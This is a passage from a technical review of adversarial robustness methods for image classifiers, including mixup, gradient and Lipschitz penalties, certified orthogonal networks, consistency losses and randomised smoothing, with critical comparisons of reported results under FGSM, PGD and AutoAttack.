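For a linear model, |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖₂ is exactly the distance from the image to the decision boundary. With α = 1, the bound therefore covers attacks that go a third of the way to the boundary, and no choice of α takes them as far as halfway. Attacks this short cannot change a linear model's prediction. The bound limits how much they can raise the loss, but the closer the boundary is to the image, the shorter the attacks it covers. In the earlier linear example, where the boundary is 0.90 away, it would cover ℓ2 perturbations up to 0.30, which is equivalent to changing every pixel value by 1.4/255.

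Zhang, Deng and colleagues expect mixup alone to help against small attacks, which they associate with single-step methods. They leave PGD to future work on combining mixup with adversarial training. The expansion explains why their claim is limited in this way. It treats a ReLU network as linear around each image, and for a linear function the worst perturbation is one step along the gradient. In a real network, the gradient can change within the perturbation budget, and PGD can adapt to this because it recomputes the gradient at each step.

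The approximation can also be inaccurate when a model is overconfident. If a logistic regression separates the training data perfectly, multiplying its scores by a large constant pushes the approximate mixup loss towards zero but increases the real one, because the model becomes certain about blended examples when it should be uncertain. The experiments that support the approximation used a two-dimensional toy dataset, so they provide little evidence of its accuracy for image classifiers.

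### Results under FGSM and PGD

Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018) extended the method to a network's hidden layers in *Manifold Mixup*. For each batch, they choose a layer at random, blend its outputs for two sets of images, and pass the blends through the rest of the network. The original method, input mixup, blends the images themselves. The table gives accuracy under white-box FGSM. The adversarial training figures come from Mądry and colleagues.

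| Dataset | No mixup | Input mixup | Manifold mixup | Adversarial training with PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36.3% | 71.5% | 77.5% | 56.1% |
| SVHN | 21.5% | 57.0% | 65.9% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | – | 40.7% | 45.0% | – |

On CIFAR-10, both kinds of mixup appear to beat adversarial training by a wide margin. But the paper gives no ε for its attacks, so the perturbation budgets may differ. More importantly, Verma and colleagues found no significant improvement under PGD, while Mądry's network still classified 45.8% of images correctly under 20-step PGD.

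The original mixup experiments had already shown this pattern on ImageNet, a dataset of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues attacked ResNet-101 networks by changing each pixel value by at most 4. The accuracies below are converted from their error rates.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| White-box, FGSM | 9.3% | 24.8% |
| White-box, 10 steps | 0.1% | 0.4% |
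| Transfer, FGSM | 43.0% | 54.0% |
| Transfer, 10 steps | 42.7% | 59.1% |

"mixup: Beyond Empirical Risk Minimization" describes the mixup network as 2.7 times more robust than the ordinarily trained one to white-box FGSM, but ten steps of iterative FGSM leave both networks with almost no correct predictions. The transfer results are also hard to interpret as robustness, because the attacker built those images on an ordinarily trained network, which probably resembles the ordinary target more than the mixup one.

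Pang, Xu and Zhu (2019), in *Mixup Inference*, trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with mixup and attacked 1,000 test images at 8/255, the usual budget for that dataset. Untargeted PGD reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 3.6% with 10 steps and to 3.1% with 200. When the attack targeted a chosen wrong class, accuracy was 1% or less. Targeted attacks are normally weaker, as they were on the paper's adversarially trained networks. The reversal suggests that the untargeted attack missed some adversarial examples and that even 3.1% overstates the mixup network's robustness.

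If a model has high accuracy under FGSM but almost none under PGD, adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget and a single step misses them. This is a mild form of gradient masking that the standard checks can miss. Verma and colleagues ran PGD for 200 steps with no limit on the perturbation, which reduced accuracy to 1% for input mixup and 0% for manifold mixup. They took this as evidence that masking was not the main reason for their gains. But the check shows only that many steps can eventually find an error, not that one step gives a fair estimate at a small budget. Their own PGD result suggests that one step does not.

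### The directions mixup leaves free

Verma and colleagues did not expect full robustness, because mixup constrains the network only in the directions that lead from one example to another. The network's output can still vary freely in other directions. For example, suppose each image has two input values, with every cat at (1, 0.01) and every dog at (−1, −0.01). Network A uses the first value as its score, and network B uses 100 times the second.

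Networks A and B both give cats a score of 1 and dogs a score of −1. On a blend of a cat and a dog with weight λ on the cat, both give 2λ − 1. Their predictions agree on every image that mixup can produce, so they have the same mixup loss for any α. However, an attacker who can change each input by 0.03 always fools B, because the attack moves B's score by 3, but never fools A, whose score moves by only 0.03.

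Real images vary in many more directions, but much more in some than in others. R₂ penalises the slope in each direction roughly in proportion to how much the training images vary along it. In the CIFAR-10 images that Prach and Lampert filtered, the average variance per direction is about 245 times larger among the 512 strongest directions than among the rest, so R₂ penalises steep slopes much less in the remaining directions. Those weaker directions contain the faint patterns that ordinary networks can use and small perturbations can overwrite.

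Blending images' hidden-layer representations instead of their pixels changes the directions in which training smooths the classifier, but the blends still lie between the representations of real images. The loss doesn't require a small change to the pixels to cause only a small change in that layer. Mixup-LR, a semi-supervised method, adds a Lipschitz penalty to mixup to directly limit how quickly the classifier's output changes with its input.

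### Adding mixup to adversarial training

Mixup might still help as data augmentation alongside adversarial training, which already constrains the model in the directions that mixup does not. In *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019) compute the mixup loss on a clean batch and on PGD-attacked versions of the same images, then train on the average of the two losses.

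Combining mixup with adversarial training mainly improved clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the combined method reached 93.6%, compared with 87.7% for adversarial training alone and 95.6% for ordinary training. The adversarial baseline also trained on both clean and attacked images, so the use of clean images does not explain the difference. Lamb and colleagues report that robustness stayed at about the level of adversarial training, including under PGD with up to 1,000 steps. In Pang and colleagues' tests, a network trained with the combined method had 89.7% clean accuracy and 42.5% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD at 8/255. Mixup alone had 3.1% accuracy under the same attack.

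The order of blending and attacking also matters. *Adversarially Optimized Mixup for Robust Classification* (Bunk, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of combining them. Mix-then-attack blends two images and perturbs the blend. Attack-then-mix perturbs each image separately and blends the results, as Lamb and colleagues do, but without the loss on clean images. The paper's own method uses PGD to perturb both images together and adjust λ, to maximise the difference between the network's prediction on the blend and the blended label. The first four rows below are for a ResNet-18 and the last two for a much larger Wide ResNet-34, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The ResNet-18 results use a version of AutoAttack that takes less compute, which came within 0.1 points of the full version for the paper's best ResNet-18 model.

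| Network and training | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 83.3% | 49.8% (100 steps) | 47.3% |
| ResNet-18, mix-then-attack | 78.5% | 51.9% (100 steps) | 47.1% |
| ResNet-18, attack-then-mix | 82.5% | 49.7% (100 steps) | 46.6% |
| ResNet-18, optimised mixup | 79.8% | 54.0% (100 steps) | 48.7% |
| Wide ResNet-34, adversarial training | 86.2% | 56.5% (10 steps) | 52.0% |
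| Wide ResNet-34, optimised mixup | 85.0% | 58.3% (10 steps) | 52.7% |

On the smaller network, optimised mixup gains 4.2 points over adversarial training under PGD but only 1.4 under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy is 3.5 points lower. Mix-then-attack gains 2.1 points under PGD and loses 0.2 under AutoAttack. On the larger network, optimised mixup gains 0.7 points, not much more than the standard error of 0.5 for one accuracy measured on 10,000 images. The paper also reports a 4.2-point gain from optimised mixup on CIFAR-100, but only under PGD.

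Bunk and colleagues note that an earlier study of overfitting in adversarial training also tried mix-then-attack and found it less robust than well-tuned adversarial training without mixup. Simply adding mixup therefore does not reliably improve robust accuracy. Searching for the worst blend seems to help a little, but each method has only one reported figure, so the results do not show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

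Softened labels may explain why some of these gains shrink under AutoAttack. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with FGSM examples that started from a large random perturbation. With ordinary labels, 20 steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 0%. When they moved 75% of each label's weight to the wrong classes, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 75%. They attribute the rise to gradient masking, and found much less masking when they trained against a ten-step attack.

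They suspect the same problem in adversarial vertex mixup, which blends an image with an adversarial version of itself and softens the label. Ordinary mixup also softens labels, and with α = 1 the larger of the two weights averages 0.75. Their experiment varied label smoothing rather than mixup, so it does not show how much gradient masking mixup causes, but it is a good reason to distrust robustness gains measured with PGD alone.

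### Mixup Inference and the attack that broke it

Pang and colleagues proposed using mixup at test time as well. Their defence, Mixup Inference, blends the incoming image x with several random clean images s and averages the network's predictions for

λx + (1 − λ)s

In the main version, the random images come from classes other than the one the network predicts for x. Pang and colleagues argue that blending should help in two ways. It multiplies any adversarial perturbation by λ, so with λ = 0.6 a change of 8/255 shrinks to 4.8/255. It also moves the perturbation to a different part of image space, where it may no longer work.

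The first reason is weaker than it looks, because blending shrinks the original image's contribution by the same factor as the perturbation's. For a linear score w·x, the image contributes 0.6 w·x and the perturbation 0.6 w·δ, so their ratio stays the same. The second reason holds only if the attacker doesn't account for the blending.

In most of their experiments, Pang and colleagues created adversarial examples for the network without the defence and then switched the defence on. For the network from Interpolated Adversarial Training, the defence raised accuracy under 200 steps of PGD from 42.5% to 63.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 89.7% to 84.2%. An adaptive attack, which took the defence into account, reduced accuracy only to about 57%.

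Tramèr and colleagues found that small drop suspicious, since an attacker who knows about a defence should usually do much better than one who does not. In the source code, the adaptive attack ran PGD separately against different random blends and averaged the resulting perturbations. Each perturbation had already failed against the full defence, and averaging failed perturbations rarely produces an effective one.

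Their own attack included the blending at every step. Each time, it drew new random images, computed the gradient through all the blends together and took one step of 1/255. After 50 steps, accuracy was 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the network's 42.5% without any defence. More steps or restarts would probably have lowered it further. The defence therefore reduced clean accuracy by 5.5 points and added almost no robustness. Bunk and colleagues point out that another method, VarMixup, relied on Mixup Inference for its strongest robustness results.

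### Semi-supervised networks

All the attack results above come from supervised networks and may not carry over to MixMatch or interpolation consistency training. The step in the theory that replaces blended labels with unblended ones still works, because squared error is also linear in the label, apart from a term that does not depend on the network. However, the final bound is for the logistic loss and assumes that the network classifies its training images correctly. With guessed labels, a similar bound could at best cover attacks that move the network's prediction away from the guessed label, and if that label is wrong, resisting the attack only keeps the prediction wrong.

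There is little direct evidence on whether mixup makes semi-supervised classifiers more robust. In FGSM experiments by Wang, Tu and colleagues, attacks at ε = 1.0 succeeded about as often against MixMatch as against Mean Teacher, which doesn't use mixup. The paper's pixel scale is uncertain, but mixup gave no clear advantage even against the kind of attack where it helps supervised networks most. The two methods also differ in other ways, so a cleaner experiment would train MixMatch with and without mixup on the same labelled images, then attack both versions with AutoAttack at several small values of ε.

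## Lipschitz and gradient penalties

Mixup does not constrain a network's slope in most directions, and one remedy is to penalise steep slopes directly. Gyawali and colleagues added such a penalty to MixMatch and called the result Mixup-LR (LR for Lipschitz regularisation). It had higher clean accuracy than MixMatch and resisted FGSM better, but they did not test it against a stronger attack. Other researchers have tested similar penalties on supervised networks with much stronger attacks, and some of those networks are nearly as robust as adversarially trained ones.

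### Three ways to limit the slope

The simplest penalty adds the size of the loss gradient at each training image to the loss:

L(x) + c ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁

Penalising the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient (the sum of its absolute values) suits defence against ℓ∞ attacks, because an FGSM step of size ε raises a linear loss by exactly ε‖∇ₓL‖₁. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) describes a trade-off in which accuracy falls as the model's Lipschitz constant shrinks. The gradient penalty acts only at the image itself, so a network can also lower it by masking its gradients.

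A second penalty compares the network's outputs at two points and penalises the ratio

‖F(x + r) − F(x)‖ / ‖r‖

for a perturbation r that makes the ratio large. The choice of r matters a great deal. In the earlier linear example with 3,072 inputs, the score changes by 0.55 per unit of distance along the weights, but only by about 0.01 along a typical random direction. Terjék (2019), in *Adversarial Lipschitz Regularization*, suggests that this is why earlier penalties on randomly chosen pairs worked poorly beyond toy datasets, and searches for a steep direction instead. Terjék developed the method mainly for image generators, but Mixup-LR uses it for classification.

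The third approach builds the network from layers that each stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. The product of these factors is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

Only the last approach, which builds a bound on the slope into the layers, gives a guarantee. The bound holds for every input, and it certifies a prediction if the margin is large enough. The two penalties act at or near the training images, and the ratio penalty penalises only the slopes that its search finds. They may make a network much smoother, but they don't put an upper limit on its slope around a new image.

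### Finding a steep direction in one step

Mixup-LR adds the ratio penalty to the two MixMatch losses:

L = L_labelled + λ_U L_unlabelled + ζ · d(F(x), F(x + r)) / ‖r‖

Here d is a measure of the difference between two outputs, λ_U weights the unlabelled loss, and ζ = 2 in the main experiments. Terjék's original penalty for image generators applied only to ratios above a target value. Gyawali and colleagues set that target to zero, so every change in output is penalised, and the classification losses must keep the network from producing a constant output.

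To find r, they use power iteration, a standard method for finding the direction that a matrix stretches most. Let D(r) be the difference between the outputs at x and x + r, measured for example by squared distance. D is zero at r = 0 and never negative, so its gradient there is zero too. For small r it is therefore approximately

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The steepest direction is the one that H stretches most, and multiplying a random vector by H repeatedly turns it towards that direction.

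H has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image, but the method never has to compute it. Because the gradient of D is zero at r = 0, its gradient at a tiny step ξr₀ is about ξHr₀. One step of the iteration is therefore

r = ε · g / ‖g‖₂, with g = ∇D(ξr₀)

where r₀ is a random vector of length 1 and ε is the length of the final perturbation. This costs one extra backward pass through the network. Virtual adversarial training, a consistency method, uses the same iteration.

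For a linear score w·x, one step finds the steepest direction exactly, because the gradient of D(r) = (w·r)² at ξr₀ is a multiple of w. With ten outputs and squared distance, at most ten of the 3,072 directions affect D for tiny changes, and one step removes all the others. Suppose two directions remain, the network is twice as steep in one as in the other, and r₀ contains equal amounts of both. After one step, the mix is four to one in favour of the steeper direction, and the slope along it is 98% of the maximum.

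However, this is the steepest direction for a very small ℓ2 change. The penalty measures the output at a distance ε, where the steepest direction may be different. An ℓ∞ attacker also chooses from a different set of perturbations. The paper does not state the value of ε or which distance measures it used.

Terjék tested the penalty on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, without mixup. Clean accuracy was 83.5%, compared with 82.5% for virtual adversarial training in the same code. Terjék did not consider the gain very significant.

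### What Proposition 1 proves

Gyawali and colleagues argue that mixup and the new penalty complement each other, because mixup limits how fast the gradient changes and the penalty limits the gradient itself. Their Proposition 1 is meant to support the first half. If the gradient of f has Lipschitz constant M, then for any α between 0 and 1

f(αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂) − [αf(x₁) + (1 − α)f(x₂)] ≤ ½ α(1 − α) M ‖x₁ − x₂‖²

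The left side is the mixup gap, which measures how far f departs from a straight line between two images. Gyawali and colleagues conclude that reducing this gap controls M.

A small M guarantees a small mixup gap, but M can be very large even when the gap is small. For example, f(t) = t + 0.001 sin(1000t) never departs from a straight line between two of its points by more than 0.002, so its mixup gap is negligible, yet M is 1,000. The gap gives only a lower bound on M. If two images are at a distance of 10 and the gap halfway between them is 0.5, M is at least 0.04. Reducing the gap lowers this bound but does not necessarily reduce M.

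The proof also assumes that f is convex, which a trained network's class scores generally aren't. For a convex function the left side is never positive, so the inequality holds trivially. The proof can drop the convexity assumption, because the definition of M makes both (M/2)‖x‖² − f(x) and (M/2)‖x‖² + f(x) convex, and together they limit the gap in both directions for any f. But a ReLU network has no finite M, because its gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off.

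The case for adding a slope penalty survives all this. It needs only the fact that mixup does not limit the slope.

### Clean accuracy

Gyawali and colleagues ran MixMatch and Mixup-LR in the same code, with five random seeds each. The table gives mean error rates and standard deviations.

| Dataset | Labels | MixMatch | Mixup-LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 12.9% ± 2.1 | 9.5% ± 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 8.7% ± 0.3 | 7.6% ± 1.6 |
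| CIFAR-10 | 4,000 | 6.3% ± 0.1 | 5.4% ± 0.1 |
| SVHN | 250 | 3.7% ± 0.3 | 3.6% ± 0.3 |
| SVHN | 4,000 | 2.9% ± 0.1 | 2.8% ± 0.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10,000 | 31.7% ± 0.3 | 29.1% ± 0.1 |

The penalty clearly helps on CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, and makes little difference on SVHN. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels, the gain depends on the baseline. The original MixMatch paper reported an error of 11.1%, and using that figure as the baseline would roughly halve the gain.

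Gyawali and colleagues measured these errors on all the unlabelled images, which number 59,750 when 250 CIFAR-10 images are labelled. The networks had trained on those images, though without their labels, so the errors are not ordinary test errors.

With 250 labels, setting ζ to 1, 2 or 3 gave errors of 10.0%, 9.5% and 9.8%, so the exact weight matters little. A single run with two power iterations instead of one gave a higher error of 11.6%. This is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that a better search for the steepest direction improves clean accuracy.

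### Mixup-LR under FGSM

The robustness experiment uses FGSM to attack the same CIFAR-10 networks. The paper's table labels its figures as accuracy, but they must be error rates, because they rise as the allowed perturbation grows and are lower for Mixup-LR, which the text describes as the more robust method.

| Labels | MixMatch, ε = 0.007 | Mixup-LR, ε = 0.007 | MixMatch, ε = 0.07 | Mixup-LR, ε = 0.07 |
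|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 68.0% ± 10.0 | 55.2% ± 4.8 | 75.3% ± 7.6 | 63.7% ± 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 53.7% ± 2.4 | 47.7% ± 3.0 | 63.7% ± 1.5 | 57.6% ± 3.2 |
| 4,000 | 57.7% ± 1.8 | 53.6% ± 6.1 | 67.6% ± 2.2 | 61.7% ± 5.4 |

Mixup-LR makes fewer errors in every row, and its higher clean accuracy does not explain the difference. Assuming that the attack corrected no wrong predictions, its success rate at ε = 0.007 is about 63% for MixMatch and 51% for Mixup-LR with 250 labels, and 55% and 51% with 4,000 labels. The difference with 4,000 labels is uncertain because, if the attack results also come from five seeds, the gap of 4.2 points in error is only about 1.5 standard errors, compared with 2.6 for 250 labels and 3.5 for 1,000.

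The bigger problem is that the attack, FGSM, probably misses many adversarial examples. The paper does not state its pixel scale, but if values run from 0 to 1, the two budgets are 1.8/255 and 18/255. Making the budget ten times larger raises error by only 7 to 10 percentage points, and both methods still classify between a quarter and two fifths of the images correctly at the larger budget. An undefended network should classify almost no images correctly at 18/255. Mixup is already known to raise accuracy under FGSM without helping much against PGD.

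The penalty may make this worse. It trains the network against perturbations found with one gradient step, and FGSM is also a one-step attack. A network can resist FGSM either by becoming smoother or by making single gradient steps uninformative. Gyawali and colleagues did not run PGD and left measuring the networks' Lipschitz constants to future work, so the paper does not show which of these happened.

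Testing on unlabelled training images may also overstate the robustness of both methods, because robustness often fails to carry over to new images. Mixup-LR could be smooth around the tested images and much steeper around new ones. The experiment justifies testing Mixup-LR with AutoAttack on held-out images, but it is not yet evidence that Mixup-LR is robust.

### Gradient penalties under AutoAttack

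Slope penalties can produce real robustness, at least when every image has a label. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, trained ImageNet classifiers on unperturbed images with the loss

0.8 L + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225 converts the budget to the network's rescaled pixel values. They started from a network with ordinary training and tested the result with AutoAttack at 4/255. Swin is a transformer, and ReLU and GELU are activation functions, which each unit applies to its input. GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU.

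| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Swin | Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Swin | Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% |
| ResNet-50, ReLU | Gradient penalty | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-50, ReLU | Adversarial | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | Gradient penalty | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet-50, GELU | Adversarial | 59.3% | 32.6% |

On the transformer, the penalty gets within five points of adversarial training with about 63% of the computing time and without training on attacked images. Gradient masking is an unlikely explanation, since AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients and accuracy falls smoothly towards zero as the budget grows. Training also included mixup, so the setup is fairly close to Mixup-LR with all the labels supplied.

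Changing ReLU to GELU raises robust accuracy from 6.8% to 30.0% with the gradient penalty, but by only one point with adversarial training. Minimising the penalty requires differentiating the gradient, which jumps in a ReLU network. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues argue that this leaves gradient descent without a reliable direction to follow. This may help explain why gradient penalties did much worse in earlier work. For example, Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network trained with a gradient penalty had half the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained one. Mixup-LR avoids differentiating the gradient by comparing outputs at two points.

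Robustness depends on more than the size of the gradient. In another experiment, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a classifier so that the gradients of its class scores followed the edges in each image, without constraining the size of those gradients. This alone gave 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

### Making the loss locally linear

A gradient penalty works only if the gradient at an image describes its neighbourhood. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, train the network to make that true. They measure the largest error of the linear approximation within the budget S:

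γ(x) = max_{δ ∈ S} | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇L(x) |

An attack can then change the loss by at most

| L(x + δ) − L(x) | ≤ | δ·∇L(x) | + γ(x)

Their regulariser penalises both terms on the right, using the perturbation where the linear approximation is least accurate. It therefore penalises a loss that is flat at the image but rises sharply within the perturbation budget, which a gradient penalty misses. It still depends on a search for that perturbation, starting at a random point in S and taking a few gradient steps.

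This is the linear function with a gentle slope that Gyawali and colleagues wanted, but here it applies in every direction around an image, not only towards other images.

Qin and colleagues also prove that a small γ is nearly enough by itself to limit the slope. A linear score can still be arbitrarily steep, but γ concerns the loss, and cross-entropy is curved, so a steep score makes the loss bend and raises γ. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 and γ is 0.01, the gradient term is at most about 0.15, ignoring the error of a quadratic approximation.

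For CIFAR-10 they trained a Wide ResNet-40-8 with a smooth activation function and attacked it at 8/255. The strongest attack, called multi-targeted, aims at each class separately.

| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step FGSM | Untargeted, margin loss | Multi-targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.3% | 57.9% | 55.3% | 49.8% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 51.7% | 50.5% |
| Local linearity | 86.3% | 56.4% | 55.0% | 52.8% |

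Adversarial training has the highest accuracy under the two weaker attacks and the lowest under the strongest, so testing only up to 20 steps would have ranked the methods wrongly. The locally linear network loses less accuracy as the attack gets stronger.

The method also needs less computation. On ImageNet at 4/255, Qin and colleagues used two search steps per batch, while adversarial training used 30. This cut training time from 36 hours to seven on the same hardware. On 1,000 images, the method's accuracy under attack was 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. The accuracy advantage disappeared at 16/255, where both methods scored about 6%.

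One of their side experiments is relevant to Mixup-LR. They trained CIFAR-10 networks against PGD with different numbers of steps and tested them with the multi-targeted attack. Networks trained with one or two steps had 0% robust accuracy, and the loss around images was extremely non-linear. Networks trained with four or more steps had about 46%, and the loss was close to linear. Training with the linearity penalty reached 44.5% with only two steps. A one-step search can therefore produce either a robust network or one that only masks its gradients, depending on how training uses the perturbation. Telling the two apart requires a strong attack.

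### Networks with a built-in bound

The Lipschitz constant of a linear layer in the ℓ2 norm is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. ReLU has a constant of 1. The product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on the network's constant, but often a very loose one. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the bound is 4, but together they leave the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1.

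Orthogonal layers avoid much of this slack because they preserve the length of every input. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to get them. First, a penalty can push each weight matrix W towards WᵀW = I, but training has time for just a few correction steps, so the layers end up only nearly orthogonal and the strict bound no longer holds. Second, a formula can convert unrestricted parameters θ into an orthogonal matrix. For example, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is always orthogonal. Third, the optimiser can move only between orthogonal matrices.

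Penalising the Lipschitz constants of a network's layers can improve robustness without guaranteeing it. *On Lipschitz Regularization of Convolutional Layers using Toeplitz Matrix Theory* (2020) adds such a penalty to adversarial training and reports consistently better robustness under ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks.

The third way led to the best recent certificates. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps every weight matrix orthogonal during training and replaces convolutions with simple shifts of the image features, which also preserve length. Its comparison includes BRONet, which uses a conversion formula (*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, 2025). The certified accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at three ℓ2 budgets. The generated images come from diffusion models.

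| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 68 million | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

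Adding generated images improves certified accuracy more than a better network design does. The images add 6.0 points to LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 and 11.6 points at 108/255. Without them, moving from BRONet to the much larger LipNeXt adds 2.6 and 0.8 points. When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt further without adding images, clean accuracy rose but certified accuracy fell, which they attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. On ImageNet, their largest network, with two billion parameters, reaches 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy at 36/255.

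All these budgets are below the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, and the certificates carry over poorly to ℓ∞ attacks. The BRONet without generated images, certified on 70.6% of test images at the smallest ℓ2 budget, kept 68.8% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255. Networks trained for ℓ∞ certificates do better at 8/255 but are much less accurate on clean images. In the same paper's comparison, the best certified accuracy at 8/255 is 35.3%, from networks with clean accuracies of 48.9% and 52.0%.

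A certificate can also be wrong because the code that computes it is flawed. Some certifiers estimate each layer's largest singular value by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives too small a Lipschitz constant and therefore too large a certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe an attack on flaws in one published certifier, which certified an MNIST network as robust on 98.4% of test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58 even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier with a machine-checked proof of correctness. At a radius of 0.141, the certified accuracy of its plain fully connected CIFAR-10 network was about 30 percentage points below the best result from an unverified certifier, 78.1%.

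## Consistency losses, from random noise to worst-case perturbations

A consistency loss penalises a network for giving different predictions for two versions of the same image. It needs no label, so a semi-supervised method can apply it to every unlabelled image. How much it helps against attacks depends mainly on how training picks the second version, which can be anything from a random crop to a copy with the most damaging perturbation PGD can find.

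### One loss, different second images

Let p(x) be the list of class probabilities that the network gives image x. Consistency losses share the form

C(x) = D( q(x), p(x′) )

Here x′ is the second version of the image, q(x) is a target, and D measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. The target is usually the network's own prediction for x. Mean Teacher takes it from the teacher network instead, and FixMatch turns it into a pseudo-label. The methods that use Gaussian noise or attacks mostly measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two lists are equal and positive otherwise:

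KL(q, p) = Σₖ qₖ log(qₖ / pₖ)

| Method | How training picks x′ | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean Teacher, FixMatch | Random shifts, flips, distortions or noise | Small harmful changes that random draws almost never produce |
| Stability training | Gaussian noise | The same changes, unless the classifier also averages over noise at test time |
| Virtual adversarial training (VAT) | One approximate worst-case step in ℓ2 | Perturbations that one step misses, and attacks in other norms |
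| TRADES, and unsupervised adversarial training with online targets (UAT-OT) | Several PGD steps within the attacker's budget | Perturbations that PGD misses, and new images |

*Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (Qi and Luo, 2019), a survey of such methods, also separates random from adversarial perturbations. Mean Teacher, FixMatch and stability training lower the average of C(x) over random draws. VAT, TRADES and UAT-OT try to lower its maximum, which is closer to the second term of Uesato and colleagues' risk bound.

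If training could find the true maximum, a small loss would guarantee a stable prediction. Let m be the difference in probability between the most probable class and the runner-up. By Pinsker's inequality, a perturbation can change the predicted class only if it raises the KL divergence to at least m²/2. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.2, m is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.125. In practice, training finds only a lower bound on the maximum, and only around the training images.

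### Random shifts, flips and distortions

The tests of undefended FixMatch and FlexMatch networks had no supervised baseline with the same architecture. Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025) provide one for Mean Teacher in *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*. They trained a Wide ResNet 28-10 on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, with and without 46,000 unlabelled images, and attacked it at 8/255.

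| Training | Clean accuracy | FGSM | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 78.9% | 4.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean Teacher | 88.0% | 43.6% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Mean Teacher looks ten times as robust as supervised training under FGSM. Its higher clean accuracy explains little of this, because the attack success rate also falls from 94% to 50%. But an attack that takes 20 smaller steps removes almost all of the advantage, and AutoAttack removes the rest. Mixup shows the same pattern.

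The result also holds on harder datasets. Under AutoAttack, Mean Teacher's accuracy was 0.01% on CIFAR-100 and 0% on a 100-class set of downsized ImageNet images. A semi-supervised method can therefore gain almost 40 points under FGSM without any real robustness at this perturbation budget.

### Gaussian noise and randomised smoothing

Stability training, which Zheng, Song, Leung and Goodfellow proposed in 2016, penalises the difference between a network's predictions for an image and for a noisy copy. It does not protect the network from adversarial attacks. Uesato and colleagues list a stability-trained CIFAR-10 network with 94.6% accuracy on clean images and 0.15% under 20 steps of FGSM with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

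The noise becomes useful if the classifier also adds it at test time. Randomised smoothing turns a network f into a smoothed classifier g, which predicts the class that f assigns most often to noisy copies of the image. The noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation σ for every pixel value. Suppose f assigns class a to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g then predicts a under every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

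R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution.

The proof uses the worst possible f. Perturbing the input by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ, and some copies may leave the region that f assigns to class a. The number that leave is greatest when the region has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. The share of copies inside then falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half until ‖δ‖₂ reaches R.

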